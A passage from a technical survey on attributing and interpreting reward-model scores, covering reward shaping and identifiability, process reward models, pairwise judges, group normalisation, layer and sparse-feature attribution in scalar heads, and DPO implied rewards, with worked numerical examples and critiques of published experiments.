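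A token's log-ratio thus combines the token's reward with the change it makes to the value $V$. When the log-ratios are summed over a whole response, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the total reward minus $V$ at the prompt. This starting value equals $\beta \log Z(x)$, the normaliser from before.

The identity is an instance of potential shaping. For any function $\Phi$ of the state that is zero at the end of a response, shaping replaces the token reward by

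$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The general definition multiplies $\Phi(s')$ by a discount factor, which is 1 here. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies. Shaping changes a response's total reward only by the potential at the prompt, which all responses to that prompt share, so comparing complete responses cannot reveal the shaping.

A small example shows how far the credit can move. Let $\beta = 1$. The reference model writes A or B with probability 1/2 each, and then always writes C. The response AC has reward 1 and BC has reward 0. The normaliser is $Z = \tfrac12 e + \tfrac12 \approx 1.86$, so $\log Z \approx 0.62$. The optimal policy writes A with probability $\tfrac12 e / 1.86 \approx 0.73$ and B with probability 0.27. Its log-ratios against the reference model are $\log(0.73/0.5) \approx 0.38$ for A, $\log(0.27/0.5) \approx -0.62$ for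 B, and 0 for C, because both models always write it.

| Token reward | A | C after A | Total for AC | B | C after B | Total for BC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid at the end | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Log-ratios | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | −0.62 | 0 | −0.62 | 1 |
| Paid at the end, shaped with Φ = 10 after A | 10 | −9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under all three rewards, AC beats BC with predicted probability $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, and the optimal policy is the same. But C receives all of the reward in the first row, none in the second, and a large penalty in the third.

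Replacing A with B in the finished response lowers the total by 1 in every row. The effect of a substitution is therefore well defined, even though the split of the total among tokens is not. The data must still cover both versions of the text. C is the only token that appears in second place in this example, so the comparisons cannot determine how another token there would change the total.

Developers use this freedom to turn a single final score into token rewards, which give the policy more frequent feedback. *RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies a scalar head after every token and rewards each token with the change in score. These rewards add up to the final score minus the score of the prompt alone. But how they divide that total among tokens depends on the scores of unfinished responses, which the data don't fix because standard training compares only complete ones.

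Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, obtained token rewards from SHAP and LIME, two methods that estimate each token's contribution by masking parts of the input. On one dialogue dataset, the win rate against the starting model rose from 48.7% with a single final reward to about 54% with either method. On another, SHAP lowered it from 57.6% to 53.8%, while LIME raised it to 59.2%. They argue that any additive attribution preserves the optimal policy. If so, good training results show only that a given way of dividing the reward helps the policy learn, not that it credits the right tokens.

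The log-ratio identity also assumes an optimal policy, which DPO training only approximates. *Se-DPO* (2026) finds that the tokens with the largest implied rewards change considerably during training.

### Which data would settle the credit

Skalse and colleagues work out which parts of a reward remain arbitrary under different kinds of data, given unlimited data. The table restates their results in terms of prompts and responses. The theorem behind the second row allows comparisons across starting states, and we adapt it to the usual case, in which both responses answer the same prompt.

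| Data | What remains free in the token rewards |
|---|---|
| The exact total for every complete response | Shaping with a potential of zero at the prompt |
| Noisy comparisons of complete responses to the same prompt | Shaping with any potential at each prompt |
| The probabilities of a policy that is optimal under an entropy bonus | Shaping with any potential at each prompt |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments, including single tokens | Nothing, for text that can occur |

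The noise in these comparisons has to follow the Bradley-Terry formula. It is informative because how often annotators choose the worse response shows how far apart the two responses are in reward. If annotators always chose the better one, the data would fix only the order of the responses, and at least the scale of the reward would also be arbitrary.

Comparisons between fragments would distinguish the two rewards in the example. If annotators compared A alone with B alone, the reward given at the end would predict a tie, while the log-ratios would predict that A wins 73% of the time. In practice, people may judge an unfinished answer by how they expect it to end, and their choices would then reflect something like $V$. Jenner and Gleave (2022) similarly note in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* that human feedback often rewards incremental progress.

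Whether the ambiguity left by the data matters depends on what the reward is for. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) observe that the true reward is needed to understand an agent's preferences but not to imitate the agent. They add that simple models of human choice are always somewhat wrong, so real data may determine less about the reward than the theorems suggest. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) makes the uncertainty explicit by inferring a probability distribution over rewards from a language model's behaviour. An attribution that holds across such a distribution is better supported than one computed from a single reward.

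### Simplifying a reward before explaining it

Jenner and Gleave use the ambiguity to make rewards easier to read. Before visualising a reward, they search its shaped versions for the simplest one. Their measure of simplicity favours either sparse rewards, which are close to zero almost everywhere, or smooth ones, which change little from one step to the next. They represent the potential with a small neural network or a table and adjust it by gradient descent.

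Jenner and Gleave tested the method on a 10-by-10 grid in which only one goal square paid a reward. After they disguised this reward with random shaping, the method recovered a reward close to the original. Rewards learned from comparisons or demonstrations still looked noisy after simplification. Since shaping could not remove the noise, they concluded that these rewards contained real errors. They found the same in mountain car, a standard control task, but the simplified rewards were much easier to read there. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still presents this approach as a way to make rewards interpretable.

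Simplicity does not always determine where the credit belongs. One of Jenner and Gleave's sparsity measures sums $\log(1+|r|)$. Over the four tokens in the example, the reward given at the end scores 0.69 and the log-ratios score 0.80. The lower score favours putting all the credit on C, but a reward of 1 for A and nothing for C also scores 0.69. The preprocessed reward is easier to read, but where it places the credit is still partly a matter of convention.

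### Step scores

A process reward model learns from a label on each step, so its score is a probability with no arbitrary offset. Raising every predicted probability from 0.7 to 0.9 would worsen the fit to the labels. The meaning of the score still depends on whether the labels record a step's correctness or the solution's eventual success. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) treats a model that predicts correctness as a reward model and one that predicts eventual success as a value model.

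With success labels, the target also depends on who finishes the solution. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) defines it as

$$q_t^{\pi} = \Pr(\text{final answer is correct} \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_t, \pi)$$

where $s_1, \dots, s_t$ are the steps so far and $\pi$ is the policy that continues them. If AC is a correct solution and BC a wrong one, A has a score of 1 under a policy that always continues with C. Under a policy that spoils half of the solutions beginning with A, the same step has a score of 0.5. An attribution of this score explains the step's quality together with the policy's skill. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) finds that current process reward models often overestimate the chance of success, so even a well-defined target does not guarantee an accurate score.

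Correctness labels don't depend on a policy, but they become ambiguous after the first mistake because a later step may follow validly from a false one. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) therefore labels only the position of the first error.

The change in a success score from one step to the next has the form of a shaping term, with the score as the potential. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes an ideal version for formal proofs, in which the change is positive along valid steps, negative at the first error and zero afterwards. Here the step labels determine the potential, which comparisons of complete responses do not.

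### Judges that match no scalar

A generative judge that compares two responses may give verdicts that no single score could produce. One reason is that the verdict can depend on the order in which the responses appear. Let $\ell(y_1,y_2)$ be the judge's log-odds in favour of $y_1$ when $y_1$ comes first. If order only adds a constant bonus $b$ for the first position, then $\ell(y_1,y_2) = r(y_1) - r(y_2) + b$, and combining both orders removes the bonus:

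$$\tfrac12\big[\ell(y_1,y_2) - \ell(y_2,y_1)\big] = r(y_1) - r(y_2)$$

In this simple case a scalar still exists, and the verdict flips only when the gap is smaller than $b$. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) does find that inconsistent verdicts come mostly from close pairs.

Position bias varies between judges. The twelve judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) gave the same verdict in both orders in only 64.8% of comparisons on average. They chose whichever response came first in 15.0% of comparisons and whichever came second in 4.2%. By contrast, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that position bias had almost disappeared in the five 2026 language-model judges it tested.

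Cyclic preferences are a more serious obstacle. Suppose three annotators rank three responses P-Q-R, Q-R-P and R-P-Q. A majority prefers P to Q, Q to R, and R to P. A scalar reward would need $r(P) > r(Q) > r(R) > r(P)$, which is impossible. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) uses this example, known as Condorcet's paradox, to show that no reward model can capture such preferences. Averaging each response's pairwise scores against the others in its group still produces a scalar, and *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this in a special case of its method. In an evenly balanced cycle, all three averages are equal, so an attribution of the average doesn't explain any of the three majority preferences.

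Cycles seem to be rare once order effects are removed. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) kept only verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the summaries was swapped, and found cycles in at most 1.7% of the remaining triples, though some of these samples were small. *TrustJudge* (2025) also counts it as a violation when a judge calls P and Q equal, and Q and R equal, but prefers R to P. A scalar can produce that pattern if small gaps count as ties. For example, if P, Q and R score 0, 0.4 and 0.8, and gaps below 0.5 are ties, only P and R are not tied. According to earlier work that *Pair Difficulty Matters* cites, ties account for 85–90% of transitivity violations.

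*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) points out that a judge that scores each response separately cannot produce cycles if responses are compared by a single number, such as the mean score. But *TrustJudge* documents judges whose separate scores favour one response while their direct comparison favours the other, so an explanation of such a judge's scores does not explain its comparisons.

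### Known rules and discarded scales

A rule-based reward computed by plain code is fully known, but the policy update may not use all of it. Normalising by the group's mean and standard deviation, as in *DeepSeek-R1*, turns both 1, 1, 0, 0 and 10, 10, 8, 8 into +1, +1, −1, −1. *ViRA* (2026) proves that adding a constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, leaves the normalised reward $A_i$ unchanged, and *SetGRPO* (2026) confirms this numerically on fixed groups of responses. A format reward that every response in the group earns therefore has no effect on the update, as *Self-Evolving Spatial Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Geometric Logic Consistency* (2026) notes.

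Normalizing rewards within a group can make a tiny term in the reward rule affect the policy as much as a large one. *ViRA* considers a group in which all responses are correct but one receives a small extra penalty. With 16 responses, the penalized one gets $A_i = -\sqrt{15} \approx -3.9$, whether the penalty is 0.001 or 1. In a group of two, only the sign of the reward difference affects the advantages, according to *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026).

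The invariance applies to the total reward. If the total is a sum of several rewards, rescaling one of them changes their relative weights and can change the update. *MO-GRPO* (2025) addresses this by normalising each reward separately.

### Which explanations are well defined

The table applies the test to each kind of signal. "Substitution" means the effect of replacing some text and keeping the rest, and "shares" means how the score is divided among tokens or steps. Each positive entry assumes that the data cover the texts involved.

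| Kind | Prompt tokens | Response tokens | Steps | Response differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward head trained on comparisons | Only their effect on the gap between responses | Substitution: yes. Shares: no | Substitution: yes. Shares: no | Yes |
| Implied reward | Only their effect on the gap between responses | Substitution: yes. Log-ratios: only as one of many equivalent divisions | Same as for tokens | Yes |
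| Process reward model | Yes, as an effect on a step's probability | Yes, as an effect on a step's probability | Yes, for a stated kind of label and, with success labels, a stated policy | Yes, for a stated way of combining steps |
| Rule-based reward (pure code) | Yes, if the rule depends on the prompt | Substitution: yes. Shares: no | Only if the rule checks steps | Yes, but group normalisation discards their absolute size |
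| Generative judge scoring one response | Yes, as an effect on the score | Substitution: yes. Shares: no | Only if the judge scores steps | Yes, as differences between separate scores |
| Generative judge comparing two responses | Yes, as an effect on the verdict | Substitution: yes, for a stated opponent and order | Only if the judge compares steps | Yes, for that pair and order; a separate score for each response may not exist |

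## Attribution in reward models with a scalar head

Because a scalar head reads a single hidden state with a single fixed vector, attribution is simpler than in a model that predicts tokens.

### Splitting the score by layer

Direct attribution treats the final hidden state as a sum of component outputs. For a scalar head, these are the embedding $e$ of the response's last token and each layer's attention output $a_\ell$ and MLP output $m_\ell$ at that position:

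$$h = e + \sum_{\ell} (a_\ell + m_\ell)$$

Before the head reads this vector, a Llama model divides it by its root-mean-square size $s$ and multiplies each dimension by a learned constant. With those constants folded into the reward direction $w$, the score is

$$r = \frac{1}{s}\Big[\,w\cdot e + \sum_{\ell}\big(w\cdot a_\ell + w\cdot m_\ell\big)\Big] + b$$

Each term in the brackets, divided by $s$, is the direct contribution of one component.

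In the arithmetic example from the first section, $w = (2,-1)$, and the final hidden states are $(1.2, 0.3)$ for the correct answer A and $(0.6, 0.5)$ for the wrong answer B. Suppose the model has one layer and no normalisation, and both answers end in the same token.

| Component | Adds for A | Contribution to A | Adds for B | Contribution to B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.3 | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.3 | 0 |
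| Attention | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.2 | (0.3, 0.5) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| MLP | (0.6, −0.4) | 1.6 | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Total | (1.2, 0.3) | 2.1 | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.7 | 1.4 |

The MLP accounts for 1.3 points of A's 1.4-point lead. Nadaf's library, reward-lens, produces this kind of breakdown for any reward model with a linear head. Its version of the logit lens stops the sum after a chosen layer and projects the result onto $w$.

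In a model that predicts tokens, the same projection gives one number for every token in the vocabulary. The researcher has to decide which token's logit to explain, and usually which other token to compare it with. A scalar head has only one output, so the researcher doesn't have to make either choice. It also has no softmax, so no other output can change the score.

Projecting an intermediate state onto the single vector $w$ shows only whether the state favours a high or a low score. In this respect the projection is less informative than a logit lens, which lists the words the state favours and often hints at what the model has computed so far.

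### Splitting the score by feature

A sparse autoencoder gives a finer breakdown. Suppose it rewrites the final hidden state as features with activations $f_i$ and directions $d_i$, plus a constant vector $b_{\text{dec}}$ and an error $\varepsilon$. Leaving normalisation aside, the score becomes

$$r = \sum_i f_i\,(w\cdot d_i) + w\cdot b_{\text{dec}} + b + w\cdot\varepsilon$$

Each feature contributes to the reward its activation times $w\cdot d_i$, its alignment with the reward direction. The alignment doesn't depend on the text, so a researcher can rank all the features by it without running the model. However, a well-aligned feature adds nothing to the reward of a response that doesn't activate it.

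The last term can matter even when the autoencoder reconstructs well. Training minimises the total size of $\varepsilon$, regardless of its direction. If $w$ has length 3 and the error has length 0.5, the error can move the score by up to 1.5 points, which is more than A's lead over B.

The formula also holds only for features of the final hidden state. Later layers transform a feature from an earlier layer before it reaches the head, and $w\cdot d_i$ doesn't account for those changes. Nadaf's library computes the alignments, but Nadaf leaves it to future work to test whether a few features account for most of the reward.

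### Two reward models, layer by layer

Nadaf applied the layer decomposition to Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM, which both have 32 layers. The analysis used about 695 pairs of chosen and rejected responses per model from the RewardBench benchmark, with 200 pairs each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity.

The gap between the two responses reached half its final size near the end of the network in Skywork and earlier in ArmoRM (see the section on transfer). This depth also varied much more between pairs in ArmoRM, with standard deviations of 0.22 to 0.34 of the network's depth, compared with 0.06 to 0.13 in Skywork. Nadaf takes the Skywork result as a sign that the model assembles one preference mechanism near the output.

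The late depth could also come from the lens, which has the same mismatch with intermediate states as the logit lens. If earlier layers encode a preference along another direction, the lens misses it until a later layer rotates it towards $w$. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, found that middle layers do contain preference information. They trained a small reward head on layer 15 of an unmodified 32-layer Llama model, and on one of three datasets it beat the fine-tuned reward models they compared it with. Nadaf therefore measures the depth at which the preference lines up with the head, and the model may have computed it well before that.

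The direct contributions are concentrated at the end of the network. In both models, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of the 200 pairs in each of the three large categories. In Skywork, the two or three MLPs before it were in the top ten nearly as often. ArmoRM's other top contributors varied more.

Skywork's top ten components were also almost the same in every category, with overlaps of 0.82 to 1.00 (1 means identical sets), compared with 0.43 to 0.67 in ArmoRM. If the same MLPs rank highest for both safety and verbosity, the ranking is weak evidence of how the model scores either. These MLPs may rank high because they write large vectors into the residual stream. Projecting the same outputs onto random directions would test this, since components with large outputs would tend to rank high on those directions too.

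### Attribution against patching

Nadaf then checked whether the components with large direct contributions are also the ones that change the score when replaced. For each of the 64 attention and MLP components, Nadaf replaced its output in the run on the chosen response with its output from the run on the rejected one. The table gives the rank correlation between the size of a component's contribution and the size of its patching effect.

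| Category (one pair each) | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Nadaf concludes that attribution does not predict causal importance. But the test used only the first pair in each category, so each correlation is computed over 64 components in a single example. Three of the six correlations are statistically significant at the 5% level, but this doesn't show that they would hold for other pairs. The sample was small because patching every component took about 30 minutes per pair, compared with 10 seconds for attribution. Patching all 695 pairs would have taken roughly 350 hours per model.

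There are good reasons to expect the two measures to differ. Suppose a patch replaces the output $o_c$ of component $c$ with $\tilde o_c$, and later components then change their outputs from $o_k$ to $o'_k$. With the normalisation held fixed, the score falls by

$$\Delta r = \frac{1}{s}\Big[\,w\cdot(o_c - \tilde o_c) + \sum_{k \text{ after } c} w\cdot(o_k - o'_k)\Big]$$

Attribution captures only the first term. The sum contains every indirect effect, including any compensation by later components.

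A small network can reverse the ranking completely. Let the score be the first coordinate of the residual stream.

- An early component E writes 1 into the second coordinate.
- A later component P reads that 1 and writes 3 into the first coordinate.
- A backup component Q checks the first coordinate and adds whatever is missing from three times the second.

In a normal run, Q adds nothing and the score is 3. Attribution assigns all 3 points to P and none to E. Removing P leaves the score at 3 because Q then supplies the 3 points. Removing E lowers the score to 0 because P and Q then both write 0.

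Normalisation adds another discrepancy between a component's direct contribution and the effect of removing it. If $w = (1, 0)$ and the hidden state is $(3, 4)$, the state's root-mean-square size is about 3.54 and the score is 3/3.54, or 0.85. A component that wrote $(0, 4)$ has a direct contribution of zero, but removing it leaves $(3, 0)$. This reduces the size to 2.12 and raises the score to 1.41.

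Nadaf's main explanation for the mismatch between contributions and patching effects is that redundant parallel paths make up for a missing late MLP, but nothing can make up for damage to the early layers. On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs had the largest contributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91) but patching effects near zero. The largest patching effects came from the first two MLPs and the first attention component (30.31, 11.53 and 6.09).

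Redundancy cannot explain the result for the last MLP, because no component comes after it and the sum in the formula is empty. Apart from normalisation, patching its output at the last token changes the score by exactly the difference in its direct contributions.

A more likely explanation is how the library handles responses of different lengths. It copies activations position by position and stops at the end of the shorter text. If the rejected response is shorter, the last token of the chosen response keeps its original activations. The head reads only that token, so patching the last MLP has no effect, however much that MLP contributes. If the rejected response is longer, the last token of the chosen response receives activations from the middle of the rejected one. Attribution instead compares the last tokens of the two responses.

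The early effects also look suspicious, because an effect of 30.31 is almost five times the average gap between chosen and rejected responses in that category (6.4). The patch combines one text's embeddings with first-layer outputs computed for another text, which may disrupt the whole run instead of isolating the preference. The library includes a check for activations outside their normal range, but these correlations come from the ordinary patching procedure.

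The negative sign is therefore weak evidence of a general pattern. Mukherjee and Sitaram's larger comparison ablated components instead of swapping them and found a weak positive correlation for scalar reward models, which is still too low for attribution to replace an intervention. Using pairs of equal length, or patching only the last token, would make the test fairer.

### Interventions that the head makes predictable

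Some interventions add no evidence to an attribution. Nadaf also extracted six "concept vectors" for properties such as agreement, confidence and verbosity. Each vector is the average difference between the hidden states of responses that have the property and responses that lack it, rescaled to length 1. Nadaf then added a multiple $\alpha$ of the vector to the hidden state and recorded the score. For Skywork, the score changed linearly with $\alpha$, which Nadaf interprets as strong evidence that the model represents the concepts linearly.

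By default, however, the library extracts and adds these vectors at the final layer. There the head itself produces a straight line. Apart from normalisation,

$$r(h+\alpha v) - r(h) = \alpha\, w\cdot v = \alpha\,\|w\|\cos(w,v)$$

for any vector $v$ of length 1, whether or not it represents a concept. The slope should equal the vector's cosine similarity with $w$ times a constant. Nadaf's figures fit this closely: dividing slope by similarity gives between 2.82 and 2.95 for all six concepts. The intervention therefore repeats the alignment measurement and does not confirm it.

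Even the alignment between $w$ and $v$ adds little to what the scores already show. Since $v$ is an average difference between the final hidden states of responses, $w\cdot v$ is proportional to the average difference between those responses' scores, and a researcher could get its sign from the scores alone.

The slope of a reward model's score along a vector can mislead. Skywork's score rises along the confidence vector with a slope of 0.766, but in a separate comparison on two pairs of responses, the model scored confident wording lower than hedged wording. The sign of the effect evidently depends on the examples. Adding the vector at an earlier layer would be more informative, because the remaining layers could then amplify, cancel or reverse the change.

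The same algebra connects two methods for removing biases from reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) trains probes for biases and removes their directions from the final hidden state just before the head. *BiasReducer* (2026) leaves the hidden state alone and edits the weight vector to reduce the influence of properties such as length, confidence and sycophancy. For a probe direction $p$ of length 1 and a removal strength $\alpha$,

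$$w\cdot\big(h - \alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p\big) = \big(w - \alpha\,(w\cdot p)\,p\big)\cdot h$$

Removing a direction $p$ from every hidden state is thus equivalent to a particular edit to the weight vector $w$. Either edit can make a reward model more useful. But a change in score after the edit shows only that $w$ was not perpendicular to $p$, which a researcher can check directly. The data used to train the probe determines whether $p$ represents length or something correlated with length.

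### Heads with several objectives

Each of ArmoRM's 19 objectives has its own weight vector $w_k$, and a gating network sets the objectives' weights $g_k(x)$ for each prompt so that they sum to 1. Leaving out a fixed correction that ArmoRM applies to the objective scores, its reward is

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{19} g_k(x)\, w_k\cdot h = w(x)\cdot h, \qquad w(x) = \sum_k g_k(x)\,w_k$$

The model's reward direction $w(x)$ depends on the prompt but not on the response, because the gate takes only the prompt as input. Two answers to the same prompt therefore share a direction, and the layer decomposition of their reward gap is exact. Difficulty arises when a researcher averages contributions over prompts with different directions.

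Nadaf's default is the plain average of the 19 vectors, and how far it departs from $w(x)$ depends on the gate. If the vectors were perpendicular and equally long, the cosine similarity between the average and $w(x)$ would be $1/(\sqrt{19}\,\|g(x)\|)$, which is 1 when the gate weights all the objectives equally and 0.23 when it selects one. ArmoRM's concept vectors show signs of this mismatch. The ratio of slope to alignment ranges from about 0.05 to 0.10 across these vectors, but is nearly constant for Skywork. This would happen if the slopes depend on the gated reward while the alignments are measured against the average.

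The named objectives seem to offer a simpler explanation because they show how much "helpfulness" or "verbosity" added to the score. An audit tested whether each of the 19 heads gives a higher score to the response that people preferred. The main requirement was an accuracy of at least 0.65. Only one head passed on 800 pairs from hh-rlhf, a collection of human choices between chatbot replies. On RewardBench, 17 passed, and 18 passed on 799 pairs built from HelpSteer2, in which annotators rated responses on five separate scales.

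A correctly labeled head can still score low on this test, because even a perfect measure of verbosity will fail whenever people prefer shorter answers. The verbosity head agreed with only 39% of the human choices in hh-rlhf, but on HelpSteer2 pairs that differed mainly in verbosity, it scored the more verbose response higher 95% of the time. The complexity head agreed with 38% of the human choices and scored the more complex response higher in 86% of its targeted pairs, though there were only 35 of these.

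The audit found a more serious problem for attribution in the helpfulness head. This head chose correctly in 67% of 200 pairs that differed mainly in helpfulness, and several heads with other labels did slightly better. The 19 heads have nearly perpendicular weight vectors, but their scores are strongly correlated because the hidden states vary along directions that several heads read. A large contribution from the helpfulness head therefore accurately describes the calculation, but it does not show that the score rose because of helpfulness rather than a property that usually accompanies it.

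### Sparse features in use

Several teams have used sparse features to explain or change scores, and they differ in how directly the features determine the score. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built the decomposition into the model itself. Their model, SARM, keeps the first half of a Llama network, passes the last token's hidden state through the encoder of a sparse autoencoder, and discards the later layers. A linear head then computes

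$$r = \sum_i z_i w_i$$

where $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ and $w_i$ its learned weight. This formula has no reconstruction error, because the head reads the features instead of the hidden state. A language model named the features from texts that activate them. One that responds to calculations and programming has a positive weight, and one that responds to harmful advice has a negative weight.

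The constraint did not make the reward model worse. The version built from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for Skywork. Replacing the pretrained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4. So the pretrained features help the model rank responses, but this does not show that their labels are correct.

The SARM edit multiplied the weight of the feature most associated with safe responses by a constant $c$. Scores for the preferred responses to safety prompts rose, while scores for all other responses, taken together, barely changed. The edit changes every score by exactly $(c-1)\,w_i z_i$, where $w_i$ is the feature's original weight and $z_i$ is its activation. The feature was therefore certain to influence the score, and the experiment tested only where the feature is active. That test is incomplete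 because the comparison group pooled rejected responses to safety prompts with responses to unrelated prompts. Pooling could hide a rise in scores for the rejected safety responses, which would undo some of the benefit.

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) analysed scalar reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They trained the models on safety comparisons, fitted a sparse autoencoder at three quarters of the depth, and ranked its features by how much their activation differed between chosen and rejected responses. They then had a language model rate the top features for relevance to safety, and kept 32. Because the ranking doesn't use the reward direction, it finds features that correlate with the preference but may not affect the score.

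Their main experiments changed the training data instead of the activations. They used the 32 features to find the pairs that most strongly favoured safe behaviour, reversed the labels of 5% of the data and trained a new model. For the 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy on safety fell from 94.9% to 75.1%, while accuracy on general chat stayed at about 90%. Reversing the same number of randomly chosen labels left safety accuracy at 93.9%. The features are good at finding the training examples that teach safety, but these experiments don't show how the original model used the features when it scored a response.

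In a more direct test, described in an appendix, Shi and colleagues multiplied the activation of one safety feature by 5 while the model scored responses. The scores of the chosen responses rose by an average of 1.04 points in 20 safety pairs and 0.02 in 20 chat pairs. Unlike the edit to SARM, this one passes through the last quarter of the network, so the result cannot be worked out in advance with algebra. The test is evidence that the feature influences the score, but it covers only one feature, and Shi and colleagues call it preliminary. The small effect on chat was to be expected, since multiplying an inactive feature by 5 still gives zero.

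The head in *SparseRM* does not allow exact attribution because it is a small nonlinear network, so the score is not a sum of feature contributions. Liu and colleagues selected 128 features that were active more often in preferred responses and 128 that were active more often in rejected ones. They projected the hidden state onto these 256 feature directions to get the network's inputs.

The feature names may not describe the head's inputs either. Suppose two features have the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$, and the hidden state is $(1, 0)$. The autoencoder can represent this state with the first feature alone, but the projection onto the second direction is 0.8, so the head receives a large value for an inactive feature.

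When random directions replaced the selected ones in a control experiment, accuracy on the three datasets fell from 94.4%, 90.2% and 93.6% to 93.0%, 88.0% and 90.7%. Most of the accuracy therefore does not depend on choosing meaningful features. Liu and colleagues support their interpretation with descriptions of the top features, such as "WRONG, untrue remarks", but report no intervention on any of them.

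In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest causal test of sparse features in scalar reward models. They generated 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one with Markdown formatting and one in plain text, and selected the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting. They set those features to zero while six Llama-based reward models scored responses. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether style distracts a reward model from content.

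Most of the leading candidates for formatting features were in layers 1 to 3. Their influence has to pass through more than twenty later layers, so projecting them onto the reward direction would not measure it. This is better evidence for large indirect effects than the three pairs in Nadaf's patching test. The search covered only layers 0 to 9, so later layers may also contain formatting features. Beyond layer 9, autoencoders trained on the base Llama model no longer reconstructed the reward models' hidden states well.

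The edit also replaces each hidden state with its reconstruction, which by itself shifts scores by 0.65 to 1.14 points in these layers. Isolating the effect of the formatting features would require comparing the edited scores with scores from a reconstruction that keeps those features.

Sun and colleagues also found that the formatting features carry over from one reward model to another, which is the most demanding kind of transfer. But the six main models all come from the same Llama base, and the features lie in the early layers, where reward training changed the hidden states least.

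## Attribution when the reward is implied by a DPO-trained model

A scalar head computes the reward from one hidden state and one fixed vector. The implied reward adds up the differences between two networks' log-probabilities at every token of the response, so it has no such state or vector. Researchers can still attribute it, but they must first decide which tokens and which network to explain.

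### Why there is no reward direction

Let $h_k$ be the policy's final hidden state just before token $k$ of the response, and let $u_t$ be the row of its output matrix for token $t$. The policy's log-probability for the token $y_k$ is

$$\log \pi_\theta(y_k\mid x,y_{<k}) = u_{y_k}\cdot h_k - \log\sum_t e^{\,u_t\cdot h_k}$$

The reference model has its own hidden states $h'_k$ and rows $u'_t$. The implied reward subtracts the reference model's log-probability from the policy's at each position, adds up the results and multiplies the sum by $\beta$. No single vector can replace the reward direction $w$, because the relevant row changes with every token. The last term, the normaliser, also depends on the logits of the whole vocabulary. Direct attribution to a token's logit therefore misses components that make the token more probable only by lowering the logits of other tokens.

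The formula is simpler at the position where two responses first differ. The tokens before that point contribute equally to both responses, and the competing tokens $a$ and $b$ follow the same hidden state. The normalisers cancel, so this position adds

$$\beta\,\big[(u_a-u_b)\cdot h-(u'_a-u'_b)\cdot h'\big]$$

to the gap between the responses. The policy's part is a projection, as with a scalar head, but the vector depends on the pair of tokens. *MetaSteer* (2026), which studies how to steer models by changing their internal computation, notes that the identity alone does not imply a common direction across examples. At later positions the two responses have different contexts, and the normalisers no longer cancel.

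### What each network contributes

In the arithmetic example from the first section, the policy's log-probability for "102" exceeds its log-probability for "112" by 4.9, and the reference model's does so by 2.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the gap between the implied rewards is $0.1 \times (4.9 - 2.5) = 0.24$. Suppose both networks have one layer, and the embedding contributes nothing to either preference. An invented breakdown might look like this:

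| Component | Policy's preference for "102" | Reference model's preference for "102" | Difference | Contribution to the reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| MLP | 4.0 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 0.23 |
| Total | 4.9 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.24 |

Attention accounts for 18% of the policy's preference but only 4% of the reward gap. Attributing the policy's log-probabilities alone would credit attention with a preference that existed before DPO training. The policy usually starts as a copy of the reference model, so it makes sense to match components across the two networks.

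A large difference does not mean that training changed the component itself. If the component writes $o$ in the policy and $o'$ in the reference model, and $d$ and $d'$ are the two networks' differences between the rows for "102" and "112", then

$$d\cdot o - d'\cdot o' = d\cdot(o-o') + (d-d')\cdot o'$$

The second term comes entirely from changes to the output matrix. The first can be large even if the component's weights never changed, because the component may receive different input from earlier ones. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) cites Lee and colleagues (2024), who found that DPO can reduce toxicity by bypassing capabilities the model learned in pretraining. A bypassed component would show a large difference between the networks even though the cause lies elsewhere in the network.

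Having two networks also allows a new kind of patch, which runs both on the same text and copies an activation from the reference model into the policy. The positions match exactly, which avoids the length problem in Nadaf's patching test. This patch measures how much the reward depends on what training changed in that activation. Patching from the rejected response into the chosen one instead measures how much the reward depends on the differences between the two texts.

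### How one comparison changes other rewards

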